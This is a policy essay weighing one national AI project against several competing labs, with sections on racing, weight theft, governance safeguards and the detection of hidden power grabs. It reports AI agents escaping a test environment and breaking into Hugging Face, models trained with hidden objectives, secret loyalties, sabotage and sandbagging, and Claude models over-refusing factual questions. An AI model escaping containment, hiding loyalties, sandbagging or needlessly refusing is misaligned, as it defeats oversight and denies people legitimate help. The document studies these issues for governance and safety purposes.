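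The limits would also be easy to drop. A single project could, for instance, let many companies adapt and resell its models, which would spread access widely. But Forethought notes that this would be a policy choice, whereas competing labs must share access to survive. A president could suspend the policy in an emergency. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can also fire the leaders of most agencies that Congress meant to be independent, so a watchdog inside the executive branch might not survive a dispute with the White House.

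Another weakness in Aschenbrenner's list of old institutions is that generals who refuse illegal orders can restrain a government only while it needs generals, and AI may end that need.

His best answer is probably his proposal, made for other reasons, that Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies join the project. He wants them in partly because a coalition would provide checks on how its members used superintelligence. If British engineers worked inside with full access, the president couldn't fire them for reporting to London. How well this would work depends on how the coalition divides control, and an ally that relied on American protection might keep quiet. Still, it would give a single project some informed outsiders, which it otherwise lacks.

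### How racing erodes safety

A separate argument for merging the labs, unrelated to usurpers, is that labs that fear losing to each other may cut corners on safety, and having more labs may increase that fear. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Suppose *n* teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't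 mind who succeeds, to 1, when it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing to an equally careful team, so the expected gain is *εes*/*μ*.
- With probability 1/*n* it was going to win anyway, and it now runs an extra risk *ε* of ruining its own victory. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

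Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which leaves a 1 − *μ*/(*en*) chance of disaster. If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, they choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

Adding teams doesn't change what a team gains from a shortcut, but it makes the team less likely to face the consequences of its own shortcut. A team with four rivals will probably lose, so it will probably never have to live with its own unsafe AI. Every team reasons this way, so the winner will probably have taken shortcuts too.

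With *μ* set at 1, the chance of disaster comes out as follows.

| Teams | Losing is as bad as disaster (*e* = 1) | Losing is half as bad (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

The percentages are not forecasts, and they rest on the strong assumptions that the first AI decides the whole outcome, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that a lone team is perfectly safe because it has nobody to beat. In reality, a lone team might cause a disaster through incompetence. But the direction of the result, which favors a merger, is plausible.

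Surprisingly, adding teams can make things safer in the model if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams gamble, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

Knowledge of one another's capabilities can also do harm. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams that don't know where they stand run no risk of disaster, but if both know, the chance is about 42%. Letting labs inspect each other's models for hidden loyalties could therefore add risk, since inspection also shows a lab how close its rival is. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, by contrast, two firms approach a rising safety threshold, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

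If five American labs merged and one Chinese lab remained, the world would still have two competing teams. If enmity stayed at 1, the chance of disaster in the simplest version of the model would fall from 83% to 50%. But for a given *μ*, the chance of disaster depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Six labs with an enmity of one third are as dangerous as two national projects with an enmity of 1, so a merger would not reduce the danger if it turned commercial rivalry into something like an arms race and tripled the enmity.

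### A newer model and what it recommends

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), published in November, presents a more detailed model. It covers the period from when AI automates the engineering work of AI research to when AI beats human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster brings the lab's reward sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but it gives safety researchers less time before each dangerous step. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

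In this model, three racing labs are reluctant to slow down because each lab's speed adds only a third of the industry's danger, while the lab keeps the whole benefit of its head start. A lab acting alone would accept another month's delay only if it cut the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points, while labs acting jointly would accept it for a cut of 0.25 points. Most of this difference arises because a month's head start raises one lab's chance of winning the prize by lowering the others' chances, without making the prize bigger.

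| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other figures follow from that number. If the chance for three racing labs is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. Below about 12%, the model can't explain why labs would race this hard. Hadshar and Davidson's estimate for misaligned AI was under 10%, but they weren't estimating the risk of a full-speed race, so they might reasonably give these numbers little weight.

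In any case, the most effective policy in Gan's table is a rule, and the labs that follow it remain separate. By Gan's formula, a single merged lab would choose the same pace as three labs under the rule, because it would have nobody to take the prize from. The model therefore supports slowing down together, but it doesn't favor a merger over regulation. (Publishing every finding at once would work as well, since nobody could get ahead, but foreign labs would read the findings too.)

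A supporter of a national project can answer that rules need enforcing. Each lab could gain by secretly breaking a common limit, while a merged project would have no domestic competitor to get ahead of by cheating. This is a fair point, and its strength depends on how well inspectors can measure what a lab does with its chips. Gan's model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would be a government's main reason to break its own limit.

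People seem to behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money but built up a private risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The opponent's choices, early habits and the fear of falling behind all helped produce unsafe choices, which willingness to take risks couldn't explain by itself. The experiment used pairs of individuals, so it can't show whether five labs behave worse than two.

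Racing may weaken the check that competing labs are expected to place on each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, and that a developer willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. If labs hide more from each other, each is less able to notice a power grab at another.

Forethought has three main replies to the racing argument. The first is that the government could regulate several labs, so one project should be compared with several labs under decent rules. Such rules hardly exist in December 2026, which weakens the reply in practice but doesn't refute it.

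Competition can also push labs toward safety. Besides probing each other's models, labs may publish safety research to seem more responsible, or build safer products because customers want them. How much this helps depends on what customers can see. A company will notice if an AI agent deletes its files, and may switch suppliers, but it can't easily tell whether the agent is loyal to someone else.

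The last reply is that China might merge its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently, and cancel any lead the American merger had gained. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the project further. And if the government had presented the merger to voters as the way to beat China, a president would find it hard to announce a pause when it was most useful.

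### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence on whether separate labs can pace themselves. More than a thousand tech workers signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier, that asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories evidently thought their employers couldn't solve the problem alone. Senator Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for a complete pause and threatened that he and his colleagues would act if they refused.

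The voluntary White House accord of September does much less. It has no penalties and, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed. It could still reduce risk. In Gan's model, if audits led every lab to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would also race faster, which would offset part of the gain.

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. The company will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

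So a leading lab can slow down voluntarily, which some people had doubted, but the effect is probably tiny. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Far more drastic restraint by one lab would also reduce the risk much less than a common rule. When Gan models one of three labs cutting its capability research to almost nothing, the other two only reduce the share of computing power they spend on such research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one a common rule would bring.

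This is the best recent evidence for some central authority over the labs. The labs could agree on a pace, but an agreement among competitors to hold back may violate antitrust law, and each lab would be tempted to cheat. A government can impose one pace on all of them, but it can do so by law, without owning or merging them.

An advantage of a national project is that one decision could stop the work, though whoever held that power could also decide never to stop it. If the government had merged the labs in 2026, the pace would have been up to an administration that, as Basu put it, told the labs in its accord to press ahead. Anthropic took only six weeks, but a lab under that administration's command would have needed permission to take them.

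### Guarding the models

A thief could steal the best American model by copying the file that contains its weights, and would get the result of years of research without paying for it. Aschenbrenner considers the risk of theft almost enough on its own to justify a national project, because he doubts that any private company could hold off the full effort of Chinese intelligence. The government can vet staff, watch them constantly, move them into secure facilities and defend data centers against physical attack.

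Harris and Harris found considerable evidence for the worry. They judged in 2025 that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Lab insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that some executives shut down researchers who asked for better security. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on all of it. Most labs had improved their security somewhat since the firm's earlier investigation, but not enough.

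Much of this rests on anonymous interviews, and the authors redacted parts of their report, so outsiders can't check the worst claims. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company understood the danger but expected no serious punishment for poor security, and feared that better security would make it lose the race. If that is right, poor security is partly another effect of racing, and heavy fines might fix it.

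In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed intrusions by their own models. A company that fails to notice hundreds of its own agents escaping might also miss a careful spy, though none of these incidents was espionage.

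The simplest argument for merging the labs is that thieves would have fewer targets. Suppose each of five labs has a 10% chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is about 41%. A single project would be safer even if it attracted more determined thieves and its own risk was 30%. Having labs of nearly equal capability makes the problem worse, because a thief can get nearly the best AI there is by stealing from the least secure one. Supporters of competing labs want them to be closely matched, so they need even the least secure lab to have good security.

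Assuming that the labs' security risks are independent makes a merger look more helpful than it would be, though. The labs buy similar chips and equipment and face the same spies, so one weakness could expose several of them at once, and the true figure for five labs is probably lower than 41%. A merger also wouldn't fix a shared weakness. Harris and Harris warn that key data-center components come from China and that a national project built with them could contain foreign spyware from the start. Making those parts in America would take years.

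A merged project would be a more tempting target, and Forethought expects it to face more serious attacks, and earlier ones, perhaps before its defenses were ready. It might not have much less to defend, because a large project would still have thousands of staff and many buildings. Forethought can't say whether the added attacks would outweigh the benefit of having less to defend. It thinks a merger is more likely to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to keep trying. The security benefit therefore matters more if the main fear is a terrorist group with a stolen model than if the goal is to stay ahead of China.

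The government could also protect the existing labs without merging them. It could set strict standards, share intelligence about attacks and lend secure facilities to any company that meets the rules. A company hoping to win a trillion-dollar market would have good reason to comply. This would put officials inside every lab and give a president more leverage over each, so it would pose some danger to the labs' independence, but the five teams of experts would still work for separate employers.

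Tight security makes oversight harder under either arrangement. Aschenbrenner's precautions include reducing researchers' freedom to leave. Researchers will have trouble warning a journalist or a judge about the project's director if they can't easily quit, they work in a sealed building and the government monitors their conversations. Private labs can be secretive too. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. But that researcher could leave and tell outsiders, and could still hope to find work at another lab.

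## The case that internal design matters more than number or ownership

A third view is that the choice between one project and several matters less than how power is divided within either arrangement. A national project could have a board that can stop it and foreign engineers who see everything, or it could answer to one person. Five private labs could work under inspectors who understand the models, or under rules that require only paperwork.

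Hadshar and Davidson, who also favor several projects, state this view most clearly. They wrote for Forethought that whether an arrangement is a good or a bad version of its kind seems "much more significant" than whether the labs are merged or separate. They could easily say which version of each arrangement they would want, so they would rather improve both than campaign for either.

This fits with their guess that a merger would do harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a power grab is as follows.

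| | One project | Several labs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad design | 30% | 20% |
| Good design | 5% | 4% |

Good design improves the result by 25 percentage points for a single project and by 16 for several labs. Keeping the labs separate improves it by 10 points if the design is bad, but by only one point if the design is good. Someone who believed these figures would work mainly on design but still oppose a merger, in case the design turned out to be bad.

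Having several labs as insurance may matter more than the third view suggests. Forethought thinks that if one arrangement would go well, the other probably would too, because both depend on the US government doing its job well, whether that job is running one project or regulating several. A government that couldn't design a safe project probably couldn't regulate five labs well either, and the number of labs would matter most under such a government.

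There is also a practical reason to focus on design. A reader who commented on Forethought's note pointed out that the president and a few close advisers would decide whether to merge the labs, but would leave the details to lower-level officials, who are easier to reach and have more time for arguments.

### A project that trains models but doesn't sell them

*Pre-training* is the first and most expensive stage of making a model, in which the model learns general skills from an enormous amount of data. Developers then adapt it to particular uses, partly through cheaper training called *fine-tuning*. Forethought suggests that a single project might do only pre-training and safety testing. The project would have to give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, and those companies would compete to sell fine-tuned versions.

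This design separates making AI from profiting from it. The law could also stop the project from buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying. If one company slanted its product toward a politician, customers could switch to another company's. No other American lab would be racing to train the next model, so the design would keep much of what supporters of a merger want.

However, the companies wouldn't be centers of AI capability, because none of them could train a frontier model. In a reply to a comment, one of the note's authors defined centralization as having "just one project doing pre-training", and by that definition this arrangement is still centralized. The project's director would control the source of everyone's AI. If a secret loyalty entered a model during pre-training and survived fine-tuning, every company would be selling a model with that loyalty. The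 project's staff would also have a better model than anyone else. The gap might be small, but the project would face no competitive pressure to keep it that way.

Forethought describes the reverse of this design, in which several labs train models but need a central body's approval before training anything significantly more capable. A commenter objected that regulation this heavy amounts to centralization, since one body decides who can train what. The author replied that it differs importantly from giving one project sole control of the technology. That seems right as long as the body treats the labs alike. But a president who controlled the body could reject every lab except a friendly one, and so end up with a single project without merging any labs.

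### Divisions inside a national project

If the government does build a national project, Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups recommends that legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments all oversee it. Legislators from every major party would receive information about what its AI can do, so a president couldn't restrict that knowledge to allies. Different human teams would run different stages of development even after AI could do all the work, so planting a secret loyalty would usually take more than one team. The project would also compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several safe places. If someone altered the model later, the fingerprint would no longer match. (This wouldn't help if the model was already corrupt when the project took the fingerprint.)

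Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, goes into more detail about the organization. The report draws on interviews with experts and takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI. It would divide the work roughly like this:

- A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could forbid the project to train a larger model or to start using a new one internally. At each checkpoint the builders would have to persuade a supermajority of the board that going on was safe.
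- One team would audit the project's precautions, and another would estimate the remaining risk. The people who manage the risk wouldn't be the ones who measure it.
- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, though a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people.
- Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, and a stand-in could argue the case to keep their names secret.
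- A separate body would track China's progress, because the builders might exaggerate it to justify going faster.

Most of these divisions are meant to prevent accidents, such as an AI escaping control. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as beyond the report's scope, although the planners would prepare for an attempted coup inside the project. Such a coup might require emergency shutdowns or military intervention. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe and, as far as possible, stay out of how the government used it, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. But a model that obeyed the president perfectly, even when asked for a pretext to delay an election, might pass every technical test, and the board would have no say in how the president then used it.

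One of the report's precedents is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. That board can only make recommendations, but Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board's decisions to be binding. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president might still be able to fire the AI board's members. Divisions like these would protect people from the project's director much better than from the president.

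### Several suppliers for the armed forces

Forethought advises buying military AI from several developers. This works only if each developer's share is small enough for the others to overcome. With four equal suppliers, a corrupt one would still control a quarter of the army's robots, which might be enough if nobody could stop them. The other three quarters would have to be free to intervene, so they couldn't all depend on a communications network run by the corrupt supplier's AI.

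A military that contracts with several AI companies may still rely mostly on one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the armed forces can get strategic advice from several companies' AI systems, but most personnel use the same one because it is better than the rest. A group of senior officers hacks that system and uses it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded, and nobody seriously resists.

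Buying from several developers also does nothing about a president whom every system obeys. Forethought would therefore divide command as well. Lower-ranking officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, much as they command soldiers now. Or a large group of weapons could act only on orders that several people had approved, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful ones. (Splitting the armed forces themselves into rival bodies is a much older version of the idea.)

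A country with only one national project can't buy from several developers unless it buys from foreign ones. So at least one of the main internal safeguards depends on the number of labs.

### A project owned by several countries

Allied projects try to put some control beyond a president's reach. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot, increase spending based on the results, and only later absorb the remaining projects. Until then, it would add one more project without removing any. Belfield thinks it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by a big technology company or a single state.

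*My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes a more specific plan, modeled on Intelsat, which governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project.

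The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six countries). Major decisions include which lab does the work, when to release a model, and limits on whom the AI may be loyal to. The United States therefore couldn't release a model without the support of other countries.

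Small details could undo this. The newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* ends with a draft treaty that requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but leaves out the founders' separate agreement. It also lets companies buy non-voting shares. If companies bought the whole 23% that is for sale, and only the other 77% counted, the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or about 68%, enough for the United States to make major decisions alone. This is presumably an oversight in a rough draft, but on the third view it is the kind of oversight people should worry about.

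The plan has physical safeguards too. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers, and each founder would hold only part of a model's encrypted weights.

MacAskill mentions Shamir's secret sharing as a way to split them. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each country knows one other point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so one country alone learns nothing about the secret. Any two countries can draw the line and read off the secret. Determining a polynomial of degree five takes six points, so the founders could use one to require six countries to cooperate.

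But a model has to be whole to run. Once Americans were running one in an American data center, split keys would no longer stop them from misusing it, and the other founders would have to rely on the kill switches. MacAskill suspects that the United States wouldn't accept those. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only its own.

MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single democracy. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so if one did, most of the others probably wouldn't. Each country would also insist on checks because it feared the rest. This is a good argument for decisions that need other countries' votes, but it doesn't help with those the United States can make alone.

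The plan's drawback is that it would leave no rival center in any member country. MacAskill favors it only tentatively, partly because it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment.

### The second nuclear weapons laboratory

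The United States has long had two public labs competing over a dangerous technology. Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and had no American rival until 1952. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked there, thought the lab was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge, didn't want a second laboratory, so Teller took the idea to Congress and the Defense Department. By the spring of 1952 the Commission had given in, and the new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, on September 2. The Commission owned both laboratories and the University of California managed them, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory* (1998).

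Teller's impatience was one reason for the second lab. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) mentions two others, a belief that people do more creative work when skilled peers challenge them and a hope that a second group would notice what the first had overlooked. Livermore's job was to pursue deliberately different designs. Its first few failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, to the delight of scientists at Los Alamos, as Bartman (2023) recounts in an article for that laboratory.

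The rivalry soon became productive. The two labs held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, and by 1960 the Navy had a Livermore warhead small enough for missiles launched from submarines. When the labs quarreled in the 1970s, Teller said they needed each other "to keep each other honest."

While nuclear testing continued, the two labs reviewed each other's designs only occasionally and informally, often after a test had failed, because a test showed whether a design worked. After the United States stopped testing in 1992, they began annual reviews in which scientists from each lab examine a series of the other's design problems. The labs share a supercomputer but write separate simulation codes so that they can compare results. The checking became thorough only after the rivalry had cooled and tests could no longer show whether the weapons would work.

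AI labs looking for secret loyalties would be in a position more like the one after 1992, because they would need to find a hidden loyalty before it led to a coup. Two public AI labs would probably need regular reviews, deep access and separate tools, which competition for the next contract wouldn't automatically produce.

The best-known case of one lab correcting the other concerned an x-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that Livermore was developing in the 1980s to defend against Soviet missiles. Roy Woodruff, who worked at Livermore, thought some of the claims that Teller and another colleague made about it were too optimistic and technically wrong. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that Woodruff wrote letters to correct the record with the president's science adviser and Ambassador Paul Nitze. He didn't send them because Livermore's director asked him not to, according to a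 summary of GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). GAO also found that Woodruff and others at Livermore had made similar claims about the laser. Los Alamos showed that the concept wasn't feasible.

Livermore's director could stop a correction from inside the lab, but Los Alamos was still free to do its own physics. This supports having several centers, even public ones with the same manager. But it is only one case, about a weapon that didn't work, and a director with a secret loyalty would work harder to conceal it.

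The labs' history gives no reason to think they could restrain a president. Both designed weapons the government wanted and had no control over how it would use them. Their competition gave presidents smaller warheads and new military options. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the two-laboratory system, lists military demand and congressional support for competition among the influences on the labs' work. Livermore had no customers outside the government to keep it in business.

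The history therefore supports treating two such labs as separate checks on a lab director, but not on a president. Even the check on a director is much weaker if neither lab has the access or time to inspect the other's work.

### Would the rules last?

The main objection to relying on internal design is that whoever runs a monopoly can drop its rules. Forethought asks why a single project would keep respecting its limits after it became enormously powerful. Suppose a law required a national project to supply five companies, and the project cut them off during a war. The companies could complain or sue, but they couldn't train a replacement. When several private labs compete, customers cut off by one can go to another, whether or not a law protects them.

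But competition also depends on law. Labs need chips and electricity, courts that enforce their contracts, and antitrust rules that stop the largest from buying the others, and the state can change all of these. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let a president reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The labs would keep their names and shareholders but would no longer be separate centers of power. Whether a president could do this is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

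The government could therefore withdraw either protection, so it is wrong to say that rules can change and competition can't. But the objection holds in a weaker form, because competition would be harder to end. A president would have to cut off several rich companies with thousands of employees and hundreds of millions of users, and everyone would notice. Ending a rule inside a classified project might only require the president to sign an order that few people ever see.

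Forethought thinks some internal rules would be hard to remove. Officials who stood to lose information or a veto would resist. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement, although this protection disappears if the government owns the company. Forethought also suspects that many usurpers would be opportunists, who would act only if they happened to get an easy chance. Even a rule that a determined plotter could remove might deter them.

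A government policy can last for decades without market competition behind it. Livermore, the second US nuclear weapons lab, has stayed open since 1952 under presidents of both parties. But none of them wanted to close it in order to seize power, so its survival is weak evidence of what would happen under a president who did.

The designs most likely to last leave something valuable with people outside the control of anyone plotting to seize power, such as a lab, a share of the chips or part of the key to a model. Good internal design then starts to resemble having several centers of power. An ally that can shut down its half of the data centers can obstruct a power grab, but it can't train its own model to help expose one.

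If so, the number of centers still matters, but more isn't always better. In a later comment under Forethought's note, one of its authors said that two projects were probably better than one and probably better than six. Other conversations had made the author more worried about racing. Presumably the second center provides most of the protection, and each one after that adds less protection and more haste.

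### Four questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement among the three positions is factual. People who favor several competing labs expect competitors to detect a hidden loyalty or a planned power grab. Supporters of a national project doubt that competitors would see enough. Those who prioritize internal design prefer to rely on auditors with full access, some of whom already work inside private labs.

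Detection is of little use if every lab then does what the president wants, so it also matters whether a private company can refuse a government that regulates it and is one of its largest customers. If it can't, private labs have much the same weakness as Los Alamos and Livermore.

The positions also differ on whether each additional lab mainly makes a power grab harder or mainly adds another place where one could start. Aschenbrenner worries about the labs' chief executives, while Forethought worries about a project with nobody to watch it.

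Finally, competing labs protect people only while they are independent of each other and about equally capable. If one lab is going to pull far ahead anyway, or one president is going to control them all, internal design is the only protection left.

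## Can rival labs detect and expose a hidden power grab?

A plotter in a lab or a government might build a secret loyalty into an AI system, hide the existence of a much stronger system, or quietly use an ordinary system for something unlawful. A competitor would have different evidence in each case.

| What the plotter hides | What an outsider could examine | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| A secret loyalty | The model's behavior, once it is on sale | The weights, training data and training code |
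| A much stronger model | Chip purchases, electricity use, new data centers, unexplained technical feats | The model, its test results, and records of how the lab uses its chips |
| Unlawful use | Traces on victims' computers, leaks, court filings | Logs of what people asked the AI to do, contracts, orders |

A secret loyalty is part of the model, so anyone who can use the model has some chance of finding it. But the loyalty may affect the model's behavior only in rare situations, and a customer can't test every situation.

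Competitors are good at judging what a given number of chips can do, so they might notice if a lab bought far more than its products seem to need. That would justify little more than suspicion, since the lab could be running experiments, preparing a new product or correcting for a bad forecast.

Unlawful use of a model is the hardest kind of power grab for a competitor to detect. If a president had a commercial model search the private messages of opposition politicians, auditors could examine the model closely and find nothing wrong with it. The evidence would be in the records of officials' requests, which a competing lab has no right to read.

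Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessment of AI still relies on public information and public products. They want auditors to see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. At their highest level of assurance, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Catching a chief executive who is planning a coup would take something like that level of assurance, but in January they judged that neither it nor the level below was feasible yet.

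### Audits of models with planted objectives

The best-known test of whether experts can find a hidden motive is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They gave a small Claude model the secret goal of producing answers it predicted would get high ratings from the software that scores models in training. The goal led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the goal had three days to find the cause of the model's behavior.

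Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the goal. They studied the model's internals, tried to get it to reveal the goal, and searched the training data for clues. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not find the goal.

Only one team lacked access, so bad luck might explain its failure. Later versions of the game used AI auditors, which researchers can reset and run many times. In Bricken, Wang and colleagues' *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single AI auditor found the goal 13% of the time, and pooling many auditors' findings raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning.

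An auditor that has the model may not need the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. An AI auditor with this tool found the same hidden goal in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for an auditor that had only older tools. The auditor still failed in most attempts, and the tool works only for someone who can read the model's internals.

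A rival lab with excellent researchers but only a customer's access is in much the same position as the team that failed. Its researchers' skill is useful, but they can't examine most of the evidence.

The best evidence against rival labs being able to detect a hidden power grab comes from *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. They built 56 models with hidden behaviors of 14 kinds, one of which was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which had a second AI write many varied prompts, it succeeded in 58%. Tools that read the model's internals were less effective, and on some models they did worse than plain chat.

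So an outsider isn't helpless. But the investigator could make ten guesses in each run, and the best tool made models continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which a lab doesn't have to let its customers do. On the hardest group of models the average success rate was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. (The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so today's best models might do considerably better.)

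*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question a model detected nothing of its secret loyalty unless they knew whom it served, and even then they detected little. In a real power grab, the list of suspects might be short, which would help them a little. Checking the training data did flag suspicious examples.

More computing power can sometimes make up for poor access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits, varying the auditor's access to the model, the number of questions it could ask and the size of the auditing program. More questions and a bigger program mattered more than deeper access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with a different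 one. Both tasks used small, simple models, so the result may not carry over to frontier AI. If it does, the computing power that gives a rival lab a great advantage over a university would help least when the developer is cheating.

### False alarms and missing models

Anthropic has also tested its own auditing methods. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. With help from an AI auditor, the researcher sorted all five correctly within two hours. This was an easy test, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Even so, the AI auditor working alone clearly exposed only one of the three. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but the AI lost it when summarizing thousands of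 them.

A lab chief plotting a power grab would want to remove the human auditor. If AI has replaced the lab's researchers, as in Forethought's scenarios, nobody may be left to read the transcripts.

Auditors do badly when a model conceals how capable it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team led by the UK government's AI Security Institute trained five models, two of which deliberately did worse on some tests than they could. A separate team of auditors classified only one model correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models of underperforming on purpose. It classified two correctly once it was allowed to train the models further.

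A lab that made false accusations like these against three rivals would have trouble getting anyone to listen when it found a guilty one. The auditors in the experiment also had an advantage that rival labs would lack, because they had access to all five models. A lab with a secret model wouldn't hand it over for testing.

### When labs have tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results in August. Each lab relaxed some of its usual safeguards to make the other's tests more informative.

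In simulations run for the exchange, Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude models to help people do harm, while OpenAI's o3 did as well as Claude or better on most measures. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which reduced their mistakes but made them less useful.

A competitor has a reason to invent tests that the developer didn't think of, and this exchange is decent evidence that it can find faults that way. But neither lab reported examining the other's weights or training data, so both were in roughly the position of the fourth team in the Marks experiment. They were also testing for bad behavior in general, which is easier to find than a loyalty someone has hidden.

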